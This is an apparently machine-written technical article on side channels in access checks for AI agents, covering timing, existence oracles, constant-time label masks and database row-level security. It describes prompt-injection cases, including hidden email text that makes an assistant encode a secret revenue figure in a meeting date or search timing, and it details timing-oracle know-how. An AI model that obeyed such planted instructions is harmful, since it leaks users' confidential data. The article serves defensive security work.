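# Side channels in access-control checks for AI agents: timing, existence leakage, null responses and padding

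## What an access check decides and what outsiders can observe

An access check is the step where a computer system decides whether a principal may read an item of data. The principal is the person, service or agent whose authority a request uses. The item may be a document, a database row, a stored memory or the result of a tool. Most checks use an access-control list (ACL), the set of principals or groups allowed to read the item. Even when every check gives the right answer, the system can still leak information through a side channel, which is an observable effect of its operation, other than its intended output, that depends on secret data. Examples include how long the system takes to respond and the length of its replies.

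*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined principals and access control lists much as engineers use the terms now. Its glossary also defines a "protected object" as a data structure whose existence is known but whose internals can be reached only through the program that manages it. That is enough protection for a payroll file, since everybody knows the company has one, but for other files the existence is most of what needs to be secret. Existence leakage means disclosing that a restricted item exists, or matches a query, without disclosing its text.

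### One requester, or everyone in the exchange

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) defines an agentic AI system as one driven by a large language model that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human intervention. Such a system plans, calls outside tools, reads and writes a persistent memory, and coordinates with other agents. A company that installs an agent like this for its staff may well keep everyone's documents in one shared store, and the agent then needs a way to find the right ones.

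AI assistants usually draw on stored documents through retrieval-augmented generation. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for an email assistant. The software first turns every message and attachment into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. It does the same with the user's prompt, finds the k nearest items and places those snippets in front of the prompt. The model then uses them to write its answer. Anything added to the prompt may appear in the answer, so the access check has to happen before the snippets are added.

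Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, the documentation for a commercial search service, describes the common form of the check. The application sends a token identifying the person asking. The service looks up that person's groups, builds a filter from the personal and group identifiers, and compares it with the access list on each document in the index. The person gets the document if their own identifier or that of any of their groups is on the list. A file in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, can have up to 1,000 entries on its list. The service can also evaluate sensitivity labels at query time, and Microsoft applies the same filtering to agents and chat applications that use the service.

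If A is the item's ACL and G(p) is the set containing principal p and every group p belongs to, the requester check passes when G(p) and A share at least one member.

An access check on the user making a request tests the wrong person's permissions when somebody else will read the answer. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to draft a reply to Bob. Alice may read everything in her mailbox, so a check on her alone lets all of it into the prompt. But Bob has hidden an instruction in his email, perhaps in white text on a white background, to look up Project X's revenue in millions and suggest meeting on that day of the month. The assistant finds the figure, $7 million, and drafts a friendly reply proposing 7 May. Alice notices nothing odd and sends it. A filter that scans outgoing mail for secrets is also unlikely to catch the leak, since a date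 looks harmless.

The proposed remedy is the participant-aware rule, under which the system checks the permissions of everyone involved before any retrieved text reaches the model. Material for the reply to Bob must be open to both Alice and Bob, and to Charlie as well if Bob has copied him in. When an item fails, the assistant asks for Alice's explicit consent if she reviews drafts, or leaves the item out if it sends mail unsupervised. Every participant has to pass the requester check separately. Where the ACL names only individuals, this means the set of participants E must be a subset of the list A (E ⊆ A). Both forms are set checks, which test membership or inclusion.

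Bhatt and colleagues hold that a system built this way "provably protects confidentiality". That seems right for text in the prompt, provided the lists are correct, but the claim covers only content. The rule does not determine how long the check takes, and the version with consent can add a delay of its own, since Bob may wait longer for his reply when Alice has to stop and decide. The same limit applies to favorable test results. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026), which describes a memory store that several agents share, reports 450 trials with every memory set to private, in which no memory became available to an agent other than its owner. A correct check should produce that result, but it counts only retrievable memories and so would not reveal a side channel.

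### The acquisition file

Suppose Dana, who works in sales, asks the company's assistant whether it has anything on buying Halden, a listed competitor. In the absent case, no file on the acquisition exists. In the forbidden case, the legal department keeps such a file, x, but Dana is not on the file's ACL. In the permitted case, x exists and Dana is on its ACL because she has joined the deal team.

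If Dana is permitted to read the file, the assistant should answer from it. If she can tell a forbidden file from an absent one, she can learn that her employer is working on a bid for Halden and trade on it without having read a line. She can also ask again with other names. An existence oracle is a repeatable request whose observable result shows the requester whether a chosen hidden item or value exists. With one of these and a list of forty competitors, Dana could find out which of them her employer is working on bids for. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) uses the same split into nonexistent, unauthorized and authorized for attacks on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, where a query that matched a forbidden row took measurably longer than one that matched nothing.

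A file that Dana never receives can still affect what she sees, depending on whether the system applies the access policy before or after the query. Let D be all the data, Q the query and P the policy that keeps only what the requester may read. Post-filtering runs the query over everything and then removes forbidden results, which gives P(Q(D)). Pre-filtering restricts the data first and runs or ranks the query on what is left, which gives Q(P(D)). For a plain selection, such as every document containing the word "Halden", the two agree, and Dana gets the same two press cuttings either way. In a ranked search, the results can differ. If the assistant asks for the ten best matches under post-filtering, x may take one of the ten places before the policy removes it, and Dana gets nine. Even when the results agree, the system does different work, because under post-filtering it finds x, checks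 its ACL and discards it.

Post-filtering is still used in large part because it can take less storage and computation than separate indexes. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) compares the two extremes for vector search. If each role has its own index, a search covers only vectors the role may read, but a vector that m roles share has to be stored m times. A single shared index stores each vector once, but searches also process vectors the role may not read. To maintain the quality of its results, a search has to keep proportionally more candidates, so a role that can read a tenth of the index needs ten times as many. When a role can read most of the data, the shared index with post-filtering takes fewer resources.

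Han and colleagues treat the widening as a slowdown. The widening also makes running time depend on hidden data, though only coarsely, because one acquisition file in an index of a million documents would hardly change the ratio.

### What shows, and to whom

The table lists where the forbidden case can differ from the absent one. The last row is an exception because it concerns an agent that was allowed to read the file.

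| Observable | What could give the file away | Who is placed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The answer quotes or paraphrases x, so the check itself has failed | Requester, steered agent |
| Wording or status | "You do not have access" in place of "nothing found" | Requester, steered agent |
| Result count | The page announces three results and shows two | Requester, steered agent |
| Ranking scores | Permitted documents change score or order because x is in the index | Steered agent; requester if the interface shows them |
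| Size | One refusal is longer than the other | Requester, steered agent, network eavesdropper |
| Time | The system spends extra time finding and discarding x | All of these, and another customer through its own requests |
| Later actions | An agent that has read x makes a telling choice elsewhere | Whoever runs the site where the agent acts |

An agent's later actions are probably the least familiar of the things outsiders can observe. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested browser agents that read a private fact about their user on one website and then did a task on another. The agents were instructed not to tell any website the user's personal details. In one scenario, the agent learned the user's trade union from a members' list and later had to register the user for a community event, either through one of several organizations or without any. Agents that had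 read the affiliation chose the matching organization in 90.3% of sessions. Across all 20 scenarios, agents that had read the private fact revealed it through their choice in 61.1% of sessions. Because an agent might also pick the matching option out of a fixed preference for it, the researchers ran comparison sessions in which the agent had never read the fact.

No access check failed in these sessions, because the agents were authorized to read everything they read. The equivalent at Dana's company would be a deal-team member's agent that reads x, then sets up a market-news subscription and ticks the box for Halden.

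The requester is Dana. Espiritu and Cash assume an attacker in her position, a legitimate user who chooses queries, receives only filtered results, can time them, and may be able to add records. Dana controls and observes less if she can only type into a chat window, where the application composes the queries and answers her in prose.

An agent steered by hostile text can observe more, because it works with raw tool results, including status codes, counts and scores, and can repeat a search a hundred times. *Position* uses Bob's email to carry the hostile text. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, points out more generally that an attacker without special privileges can plant instructions in documents of low classification, which the check correctly lets through. For example, a supplier could write to Dana with a hidden instruction to search for Halden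 and offer a meeting on Tuesday if the search is slow and on Thursday if it is quick. The participant-aware rule keeps the text of x out of the prompt, but it does not stop this attack if the system searches before it checks, because the choice of day depends only on how long the search takes.

Another customer of the same service may share machines or caches with Dana's company but never receives any of the company's replies. This customer can observe only the speed of its own requests, which can depend on what other customers did a moment ago. Forough and colleagues include compromised co-tenants among the adversaries of agent systems and list resistance to leaks through timing, caches and related hardware signals as one of nine security goals.

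A network eavesdropper sees only encrypted traffic. Encryption hides the wording of a refusal, but encryption alone doesn't hide its approximate length or when it arrives. Shahriar and colleagues cite work by Jeong and colleagues (2025) in which a network observer could infer traits of users from an agent's traffic. Padding the messages can help against this observer but not against Dana, whose software removes the padding before she reads the reply.

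### Indistinguishability

All this suggests a definition. Call everything that an observer receives, including text, status, counts, scores, sizes and arrival times, that observer's view. Take a principal p barred from item x, and let p choose requests in any way at all, including in the light of earlier replies. The system has indistinguishability for p and x if, for every collection of data D that lacks x and every possible view v,

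Pr(view = v, given data D) = Pr(view = v, given data D plus x).

The equation compares distributions, so the two replies need not be identical. A language model's phrasing and the network's delay may vary from one reply to the next, as long as they vary in the same way whether or not x exists. Shahriar and colleagues similarly distinguish a leak, which happens in a single session, from a channel, which is a property of the distribution over many sessions. Dana could therefore guess correctly by luck without a channel, or learn nothing in one session even though a channel exists.

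Developers can test parts of the definition directly. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that drew up a common pool of candidates, ranked them, and only then removed documents belonging to other agents. Alice received none of Bob's documents, but the scores and order of her own depended on where his were in the pool. After the repair, a test ran Alice's searches with and without Bob's private documents and required the order and scores of her results to match bit for bit. The test also ran with access control off to confirm that Bob's documents changed the ranking. If they didn't, the test would pass even on a broken system. The test covers order and scores but not timing.

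Exact equality is a lot to ask of software on shared hardware, so it helps to measure how far a system falls short. Write P₀(v) for the probability of view v in the absent case and P₁(v) for its probability in the forbidden case. The total variation distance between them is

V = ½ · Σ |P₀(v) − P₁(v)|,

with the sum running over all views. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they never overlap.

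If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, Dana's best guess on seeing v is the case that makes v more probable. Her chance of being right is then half the sum, over all v, of the larger of P₀(v) and P₁(v). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the absolute difference between them, and each distribution adds up to 1, so her chance is (1 + V)/2, which is no better than a coin toss when V = 0. *Indistinguishability and Energy Sensitivity of Asymptotically Gaussian Compressed Encryption* (2017) uses the same expression as the upper limit on an attacker's success against a cipher.

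Cryptographers often report the attacker's "advantage" instead, which is defined in two ways. *Oblivious-Transfer Amplification* defines it as the difference between how often a test returns yes under one distribution and under the other, which equals V for the best test. *Quantifying Side-Channel Leakage in Public Metrology Releases* (2026) defines it as the probability of guessing correctly minus one half, or V/2.

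Even when V is small, Dana can improve her guess by asking repeatedly. If a reply is slow 30% of the time when there is no file and 50% of the time when there is one, V is 0.2 and a single question lets her guess right 60% of the time. If the delays are independent, her chance of guessing right rises to about 85% after 25 questions and about 98% after 100. *Quantifying Side-Channel Leakage in Public Metrology Releases* gives a general upper bound. When one observation contributes at most ε of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, L independent observations have a V of at most √(Lε/2). A designer who relies on that bound and wants to allow a hundred times as many requests must cut ε to a hundredth of its value.

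The definition comes from noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) for systems modelled as state machines. Users issue commands, each command may change the state, and an output function gives what each user sees in that state. A group of users does not interfere with a given user through certain commands if deleting every use of those commands by the group, from any command history, leaves that user's output unchanged. Their first example is almost the same as Dana's. The commands are those that create, write, modify or delete a file F, which did not exist at the start. A user with whom these commands do not interfere will always get the answer that F does not exist, whatever anybody has done to it since. For permissions that change over time, they attached conditions to the guarantee, so that it could lapse on the day the legal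 department adds Dana to the list.

Goguen and Meseguer's model is deterministic, and indistinguishability replaces equal outputs with equal distributions. The larger difference is in what counts as output. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that the output function contains everything the system gives its users, such as screen displays and listings. A proof of noninterference therefore covers delays only if that function includes them. They also set aside inference from authorized information, which indistinguishability does not address either. If Dana is allowed to open the chief executive's calendar and finds three dinners with Halden's chairman, she can draw her own conclusions without the assistant's help.

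## Constant-time set checks and what they hide

The arrival time of a reply is part of an observer's view, so an access check can break indistinguishability by taking longer for some secrets than for others. The study of timing attacks began with Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, which showed that an attacker could find fixed Diffie-Hellman exponents and factor RSA keys by carefully timing private-key operations, often with only known ciphertexts. The usual defense is constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on its secret inputs. Such code can be slow, and it may still take longer when a public input is longer. The same methods work on set checks, which are much simpler than RSA.

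### How an ordinary check leaks

A request to an agent or a tool server usually carries a token, a secret string that proves whose authority the request uses. Many programs compare the token with the correct string from left to right and stop at the first mismatch, so a guess with a wrong first character fails slightly sooner than one whose first ten characters are right. A token of 32 hexadecimal characters has 16³² possible values (about 3 × 10³⁸), too many to try. But if the timing reveals each correct character, an attacker can find the characters one at a time, with at most 16 guesses for each and 512 for the whole token. Each guess may need to be repeated many times to average out the timing noise.

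The timing differences are tiny. GCVE's *Observable Timing Discrepancy*, a database page that reproduces security notices, includes an advisory with measurements from September 2026 for Grav, a program for managing websites. The person who reported the flaw timed PHP's ordinary string comparison on one machine. With 4,096-byte strings, a mismatch at the start took about 14 nanoseconds to detect, and one at the end took about 338. With 32-character strings, the length Grav uses, the times were about 14 and 17 nanoseconds. The reporter did not attempt the attack over a network, where delays vary by milliseconds.

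Even on the same machine, the attack probably takes more than 512 guesses. The long comparison processed more than 12 bytes per nanosecond, too fast for a loop that handles one byte at a time, so PHP presumably compares bytes in blocks. If a block holds eight characters, the attacker has to get all eight right before the time changes, which can take 16⁸ (about 4 billion) guesses.

When the check is on an item's labels, the secret is the set of labels. Suppose Dana's company puts numbered labels on its files, and a reader must hold every label that a file carries. The Halden file x requires label 3 (employees), label 70 (legal) and label 200 (the Halden bid). Dana holds 3, 5 (sales) and 130 (London office). An ordinary check looks like this:

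```
for label in required:
    if label not in held:
        return DENY
return ALLOW
```

For Dana, the loop passes label 3 and stops at label 70. Suppose her agent can ask for a credential with fewer labels than she holds, as a cautious agent might for a narrow task. If it drops label 3, the loop stops one step sooner, and Dana learns that x requires label 3. Dropping 5 or 130 changes nothing. She can't learn about required labels that come after the first one she lacks. A company lawyer who holds 3 and 70 would learn more, because the loop would reach a third label, and could infer that the file belongs to something more secret than ordinary legal work.

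Checking group membership can also leak information about other people. Suppose the ACL of x names a group called Deal Team, which contains the group M&A Legal, which contains some outside lawyers. A check that starts from the ACL has to open each group and look for Dana. Because she isn't in any of them, it searches them all, which takes longer with more members and deeper nesting. If the deal team triples in size, Dana's refusals get slower. If the check instead starts from Dana and works upward through the groups that contain her, its time depends on her own memberships, most of which she knows. Microsoft's search service works in this direction.

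Whether anyone can detect such differences depends on how long each step takes. A comparison in memory takes about a nanosecond, but a step that queries a directory server can take a millisecond. In that case, an observer may well be able to detect one extra label or nested group over a network.

### Checks that always do the same work

A constant-time comparison of two strings of length n looks at every byte and keeps a running record of the differences:

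```
difference = 0
for i = 0 to n-1:
    difference = difference OR (a[i] XOR b[i])
return difference == 0
```

The XOR of two bytes is zero only when the bytes are equal, and OR never turns a 1 back into a 0. One mismatch anywhere therefore leaves a nonzero result, but the loop still runs to the end.

The same idea works for checking membership in a list. The code compares Dana's identifier with every entry, even after finding a match, and combines the results. It also must avoid an "if" inside the loop, because a processor may take a different time on each side of a branch. For 64-bit identifiers, let x be the XOR of the two values being compared. The top bit of (x OR −x) is 1 when x is nonzero and 0 when x is zero, so shifting that bit to the lowest position gives 1 for "different" and 0 for "equal" without a branch.

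A company has a fixed and fairly small number of labels, so they can be checked more neatly, with bitwise operations. The required labels form a row of bits, R, with a 1 in position i if the item requires label i, and the reader's labels form a second row, H, in the same way. Bit i of R AND NOT H is 1 exactly when the item requires label i and the reader lacks it, so the reader holds every required label exactly when R AND NOT H is zero.

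With 256 labels, each mask fills four 64-bit words. Label n goes into word ⌊n/64⌋ at position n mod 64, which puts label 70 in word 1 at position 6, where it has the value 2⁶ = 64. For Dana and the Halden file, the words are:

| Word | Labels | R (required) | H (held by Dana) | R AND NOT H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–63 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 64–127 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| 2 | 128–191 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 192–255 | 256 | 0 | 256 |

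```
missing = 0
for i = 0 to 3:
    missing = missing OR (R[i] AND NOT H[i])
return missing == 0
```

The result is 64 OR 256 = 320, which is not zero, so the check denies access. If Dana joins the deal team and receives labels 70 and 200, every word in the last column becomes 0 and the check passes. Either way, the processor performs the same thirteen operations: four NOTs, four ANDs, four ORs and a comparison with zero. But the number 320 has to stay inside the function because it reveals information about which labels Dana lacks. If it appeared in an error message or a shared debug log, she could learn what the mask was meant to hide.

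The other set checks fit the same form. The requester check passes when G(p) AND A is not zero, and the participant-aware rule passes when E AND NOT A is zero. But these checks need much larger masks, because a company has many more people than labels. A mask for 100,000 principals takes 1,563 words, or about 12.5 kilobytes, so masks for a million documents would take about 12.5 gigabytes. Label masks for the same documents take 32 megabytes.

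### Sets of different sizes

For people and groups, a list is usually more practical than a mask, but longer lists take longer to loop over. A full scan of an ACL with 12 entries would hide who is on it, but the time taken would still reveal roughly how many entries it has. Padding every list to a fixed maximum length with dummy entries that match nobody prevents this.

If a list has 1,000 entries, SharePoint's limit, and Dana belongs to 50 groups, a full comparison takes 50,000 steps per document. At a nanosecond per step, that is 50 microseconds, which is negligible for one file but adds up to 50 seconds for an index of a million. Rounding each list up to the next power of two is faster. It leaves eleven possible lengths from 1 to 1,024, so Dana can learn a list's rough length but not its exact length.

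Token comparisons have the same weakness. Python's standard library includes compare_digest, a function for comparing secrets that does not stop early when the contents differ. According to Python's *hmac* documentation, if the two inputs have different lengths, an attacker could in theory learn their lengths and types, but not their values. Since Python 3.10, the function has used a routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library when available.

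compare_digest tests equality, not inclusion, but it can still check whether R is a subset of H, because that is true exactly when R AND H equals R. A Python program can store each mask as 32 bytes, compute R AND H byte by byte, and pass the result and R to compare_digest. Storing the mask as a single Python integer would be a mistake, because Python uses less memory for smaller numbers, so the time an AND takes would depend on the highest label in the set.

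### Token checks in agent software

Several security notices from 2025 and 2026 describe early-exit token comparisons in software that runs or serves AI agents. The CVE Program's *vLLM vulnerable to timing attack at bearer auth* (2025) reports that the API key check in vLLM, a widely used engine for running language models, took longer the more characters were correct. It rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had the same flaw in its check of the token for its hooks, the addresses through which outside programs can trigger it. GitHub's *OpenClaw has non-constant-time token comparison in hooks authentication* (2026) notes that an attacker would need many requests and that network delays can make reliable measurement difficult. GitLab's *mcp-ssh-tool has file transfer path policy bypass and bearer token comparison hardening* (2026) lists another such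 comparison in a server that gives agents remote access to machines.

Developers have also left the leak open after trying to close it. OpenClaw had a safe comparison function by April 2026, but GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) reports that several parts of the program still checked the lengths first and stopped if they differed. Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a fuller copy of the notice, rates the leak as low severity and mentions no way to bypass authentication. In Hono, a web framework, the function that compared credentials was called timingSafeEqual, but it hashed both values and compared the hashes with JavaScript's ordinary equality operator, which can stop early (GitHub's *Hono added timing comparison hardening in basicAuth and bearerAuth*, 2026).

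Hashing before comparing removes most of the danger for a long random token. The hash has a fixed length, so the comparison no longer depends on the token's length. An attacker who learns the first few characters of the hash still can't work backward to the token, and a nearly correct guess has a completely different hash. Hashing protects a short or common password less well, because the attacker can hash a dictionary offline and keep the entries that match the leaked characters.

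The vLLM and OpenClaw notices describe possible attacks and report no case in which anyone recovered a token this way. They all concern tokens, not set checks. It is sensible to prioritize tokens, since a stolen token gives access to everything its owner can read, while a leaky label check reveals a label or two. But the lack of advisories about label loops is weak evidence that they are safe.

### Compilers and interpreters

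A compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, also tries to make the program faster and may cut work that doesn't affect the result. In the mask check, once "missing" is nonzero it can never return to zero, so a compiler could legitimately add an early exit to the loop. *Breaking Bad* (2024) found leaks introduced by compilers in five of eight cryptographic libraries, including one whose source code had been formally proven free of such leaks. Among other changes, the compilers had added early exits to loops and replaced bit masks with branches.

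*Fun with flags* (Geimer and Maurice, 2025) traces how this happens. In one example, the cryptographic library BearSSL looks up a secret position in a table by reading every entry and using a mask of all ones or all zeros to keep the right one. The LLVM compiler first simplifies the mask arithmetic into a "select" instruction, which chooses between two values. This is still safe, because the processor can carry out a select without branching. But since the choice stays the same throughout the inner loop, a later compiler stage moves it outside the loop. There it becomes a branch that skips the loop for every entry except the wanted one, so the secret position affects which instructions run.

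LLVM 18 introduced leaks into BearSSL's constant-time code that LLVM 12 did not, so code that passed its tests can start to leak after a routine compiler upgrade. Geimer and Maurice removed every compiler-introduced leak from the constant-time code in their benchmark by turning off a handful of optimizations through compiler settings. With those optimizations off, BearSSL ran 3.3% slower on average under LLVM, but the slowdown varied so much between operations that they did not consider it significant. Their detection tool compares runs on 16 random secrets, so it can miss a leak that none of those secrets triggers.

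A more direct remedy would be an instruction to the compiler. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes __builtin_ct_select, a function that chooses between two values and prevents later compiler stages from turning the choice into a branch. The Clang part, in LLVM's *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, was still a proposed patch in March 2026. Until such support is common, developers need to test the compiled program as well as the source, as *DALC-CT* (2026) recommends. *FreeSBee* (2026) does so with a static estimate of the best and worst running times and a statistical test on real measurements.

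The CVE Program (2023) recorded that, in Python up to version 3.9.1, optimizations could defeat the constant-time behavior of even the library function compare_digest, through the variable that accumulates the differences.

For an agent's access check, though, compilers are probably not the main worry. A stray branch in a four-word mask changes the time by a few nanoseconds. Someone running programs on the same processor might detect that, but Dana, who reaches the check over a network and through a language model, almost certainly could not.

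### What the mask leaves visible

The mask hides which label failed. If Dana's label set H lacks a required label, so does every subset of H, so she gets the same denial whichever of her labels she drops. She can learn from the check only that she lacks at least one required label.

The conclusion that Dana can't tell whether x exists depends on several further premises. One is that a denied request gets the same reply as a request for a file that doesn't exist. Otherwise, she can tell the two cases apart without measuring response times.

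The check must also run when the file does not exist. There is then no R to test, and a program that returns as soon as its search finds nothing skips the check. To avoid this, the program can test H against a dummy mask that requires a reserved label, say number 255, which nobody holds. The system should also give label 255 to any unlabeled file until somebody classifies it, because a file that has lost its labels has R = 0, which lets everybody in.

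To get R, the system has to find x and load its labels before it can test them. A database lookup that finds a record does different work from one that finds nothing, and the difference in time can be thousands of times larger than any from the mask. Row-level security, in which the database applies the policy to each row, does not remove this difference. After the check, many systems write an audit log entry if they denied access but not if the file doesn't exist. If the reply waits for that entry, the forbidden case is slower by one disk write.

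### Equalizing the slow step

Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat interface, leaked whether an account existed through the response time of its sign-in page. The program stores passwords as bcrypt hashes, which are deliberately slow to compute so that a thief can't test many guesses. At sign-in, it computed the hash only if it had found an account. According to Open WebUI's *Authentication Timing Side-Channel*, an attempt took about 150 milliseconds for an existing account and about 5 for a nonexistent one, a difference large enough to tell which email addresses in a list have accounts with very few attempts on each. Sync-in, a file-sharing server, had a similar flaw in 2026. The advisory that GCVE reproduces lists averages of 350 to 400 milliseconds for existing accounts and 95 to 100 for nonexistent ones.

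The developers of Open WebUI fixed this by comparing the submitted password with a fixed dummy hash whenever there is no account or no active credential. Every attempt now runs one bcrypt computation, and the ratio of response times between the two cases fell from between 20 and 40 to about 1.03. The dummy comparison has to take as long as the real one, which it doesn't on installations that use argon2, a different password hash. There, attempts on existing accounts run argon2 while attempts on nonexistent ones still run bcrypt, so the times diverge again.

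Open WebUI accepts the remaining difference, which it describes as less than a millisecond and attributes to the database lookup, the Python interpreter, the processor, the operating system and the network. The measured ratio does not quite establish this, since 3% of 150 milliseconds is 4.5 milliseconds. Most of that may be ordinary variation between runs, but then the measurement was too coarse to show how small the true difference is. The decision still seems reasonable, partly because Open WebUI limits sign-ins to 15 attempts per email address every three minutes, so an attacker who needs 1,000 measurements of one address has to wait 200 minutes. The limit applies per process unless the installation uses Redis, a shared data store, so a server with several processes may allow more attempts. It also does not restrict how many different addresses an attacker tries.

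The developers also considered making every sign-in take the same time but decided against it. They objected that this time would have to match the worst case, which would slow down every legitimate user, and that a precise enough attacker could observe the work done before the waiting begins. The second objection applies to an attacker who shares the machine, but not to one who receives only the finished reply and so can't see when the waiting began.

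Ibexa, which makes software for business websites, chose the fixed time. Its login page had used random delays to hide whether an account existed, but in June 2022 the company announced that these were not good enough in some situations, according to GCVE. Random delays make each measurement noisier but don't remove the difference in averages. Ibexa replaced them with a setting for how long every login should take. If a login takes longer than that, its timing can again reveal whether the account exists, so the software logs a warning and the administrator should then raise the setting. This may happen often when a server is under heavy load.

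### Constant time for a whole agent

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a design for agents that read untrusted text. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model, with no access to tools, extracts what the plan needs from emails and documents. Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it, and an interpreter checks these records before each tool call. When the plan sends a value by email, all the recipients must be permitted readers, which is again the test E ⊆ A.

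Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that these rules alone do not block leaks through timing or the number of steps. If a plan fetches a harmless web page once for each unit of a secret number, no request contains the secret, but the page's owner can learn it by counting the visits. For loops whose length depends on a secret, Tallam and Miller propose capping the number of rounds, merging the calls into one, or blocking calls that change anything until the user confirms. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) lists CaMeL's retries after a policy error as another leak, which needs a separate remedy.

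To reduce timing leaks, Tallam and Miller propose taking precise clocks away from untrusted code or making them less accurate, extending each sensitive operation to its worst-case duration, and running tool calls in a fixed order at fixed times. As future work, they suggest adapting the constant-time methods of HACL, a verified cryptographic library, to CaMeL's interpreter. They report no tests of these measures, so there is no evidence yet of how much leakage the measures would remove or how much they would slow an agent.

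Taking away the clock would not help against Dana, who can time the reply herself. Nor would it stop another program on the same hardware. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) inferred which approval setting an agent was using from a neighboring process that timed only its own work on a shared graphics processor. Padding every request to its worst-case duration would work against Dana, but it would slow down short requests. Tallam and Miller themselves put a single call to GPT-4 at one to two seconds and a task that processes ten emails at more than ten seconds. If the number of emails is secret, a request that involves none of them must also take more than ten seconds.

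A fixed order of tool calls is even harder to achieve, because agents choose their next step based on what they have just read. To hide that choice, the agent would have to make the calls for both options and discard the results it doesn't need. An agent can do this with searches, but not with actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

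## Timing leakage from database work around the check

A mask check takes a few nanoseconds. Finding the item in the database and looking up the data the policy needs can take 100,000 times as long. An ordinary user can time part of this database work over a network.

Many companies have the database check access through row-level security, which attaches a policy to a table so that each user's queries return only the rows the policy allows. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the policy is a true-or-false expression that the database evaluates for each row as part of the query. Developers then write the rule once instead of in every application or agent that uses the table.

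Suppose Dana's company keeps a table of internal documents, with a column naming the company each one concerns. Dana asks for the rows where that column is "Halden", and PostgreSQL adds the condition that she must be allowed to read the row. If x is the only internal document about Halden, she gets an empty result in the forbidden case, just as in the absent case.

### Which condition runs first

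PostgreSQL now has two conditions to test, Dana's and the policy's. Testing the policy first is safer, because Dana's condition may contain a function she wrote herself. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* gives an example in which a user writes a function that prints every value it receives, and declares that it needs almost no computation. The query planner, which chooses how to carry out a query, puts the conditions that need the least computation first, so the function prints private phone numbers before the restriction removes them. Built-in functions can also leak data through error messages. For example, a division fails if a hidden row contains a zero.

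But testing the policy first is often very slow. The database usually can't use an index, a sorted copy of a column that lets it go straight to the matching rows, because the policy depends on facts about the user that the company keeps in a different table. It therefore has to test every row. *RLS Side Channels* (Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison, 2023) calculates that a policy taking 200 microseconds per row would need more than an hour for a table of 20 million rows. If the database tests Dana's condition first, it uses an index to find the few Halden rows in well under a millisecond and runs the policy only on those.

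PostgreSQL compromises by letting a condition run before the access check if it uses only functions marked as leakproof. The mark means that a function reveals nothing about its inputs through errors or messages, but it doesn't cover running time. Equality, less-than and greater-than comparisons generally have this mark, but division doesn't.

PostgreSQL's developers have long known about this gap. Haas (2012), one of those developers, wrote that a related protection for views, then new, didn't stop timing attacks but did prevent overt leakage, which was good enough for many uses. The current documentation is stricter, warning that users can measure how long queries take and that if such covert channels are a concern, "it is probably unwise to grant any access to the data at all". That advice doesn't help much when a company wants one agent to serve both Dana and the legal department from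 the same table.

### How hidden rows add time

If the database runs Dana's query Q on the whole table D before it applies the policy P, the total time is roughly

T ≈ t(Q, D) + t(P, Q(D)).

The first term is the time to find the matching rows, Q(D), including hidden ones, and the second is the time to apply the policy to them. If Q(D) contains n rows and the policy takes time c per row, the second term is about cn. In the absent case, n is 0, so the policy never runs. In the forbidden case, the policy runs once and rejects x. The forbidden case therefore takes longer by c, plus or minus any difference in search time.

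Whether Dana can detect this depends on how large c is compared with the ordinary variation in everything else. Dar and colleagues timed index lookups over Amazon's cloud network and found that 80% took between 310 and 360 microseconds, so two lookups usually differed by less than 50 microseconds. A policy that compared the user's name with a name stored in the row added about 16 microseconds on average, while one that looked the user up in a separate table added about 130. The separate table leaks more, but it is the more common design because an administrator can change somebody's permissions in one place.

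### The 2023 existence oracle

Dar and colleagues built an existence oracle against a model of a hospital database. The table held 2 million random patient records from five sites, and the policy let each doctor see only the patients at their own site. On PostgreSQL 13.7, a doctor's query for an ID number took 377 microseconds on average when no patient had it. The query took 881 microseconds when the number belonged to a patient the doctor could see and 890 when it belonged to a hidden patient. The last two times are almost the same because the policy runs in both cases.

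The researchers decided whether an ID number existed by comparing its query time with the times of queries whose answers they already knew. They used the fastest of ten attempts, which works better than an average when most of the noise comes from a busy server or network, because such noise only adds time. They repeated the test every three minutes for 24 hours on a managed Amazon database that was also handling other work. The test classified ID numbers correctly 99.77% of the time from a machine in the same data-center zone, and 99.63% from another zone up to 100 kilometers away.

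The time can also reveal the number of hidden rows. When the researchers searched for patients of a given age, the time rose linearly with the number of matches, as the formula predicts.

Microsoft's SQL Server leaked less under the same policy, averaging 386 microseconds for nonexistent patients and 404 for hidden ones. Dar and colleagues believe this is because SQL Server looks up the doctor's site while it searches for the patient, whereas PostgreSQL does so only afterwards. The averages moved further apart, to 421 and 841 microseconds, when the policy had to query a directory service about group membership. For the search by age, SQL Server's planner tested the policy first, and the time stopped depending on the number of hidden rows. The same table and policy can therefore leak under one query and not under another, depending on how the planner orders the steps for speed.

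### Running the policy on a stand-in row

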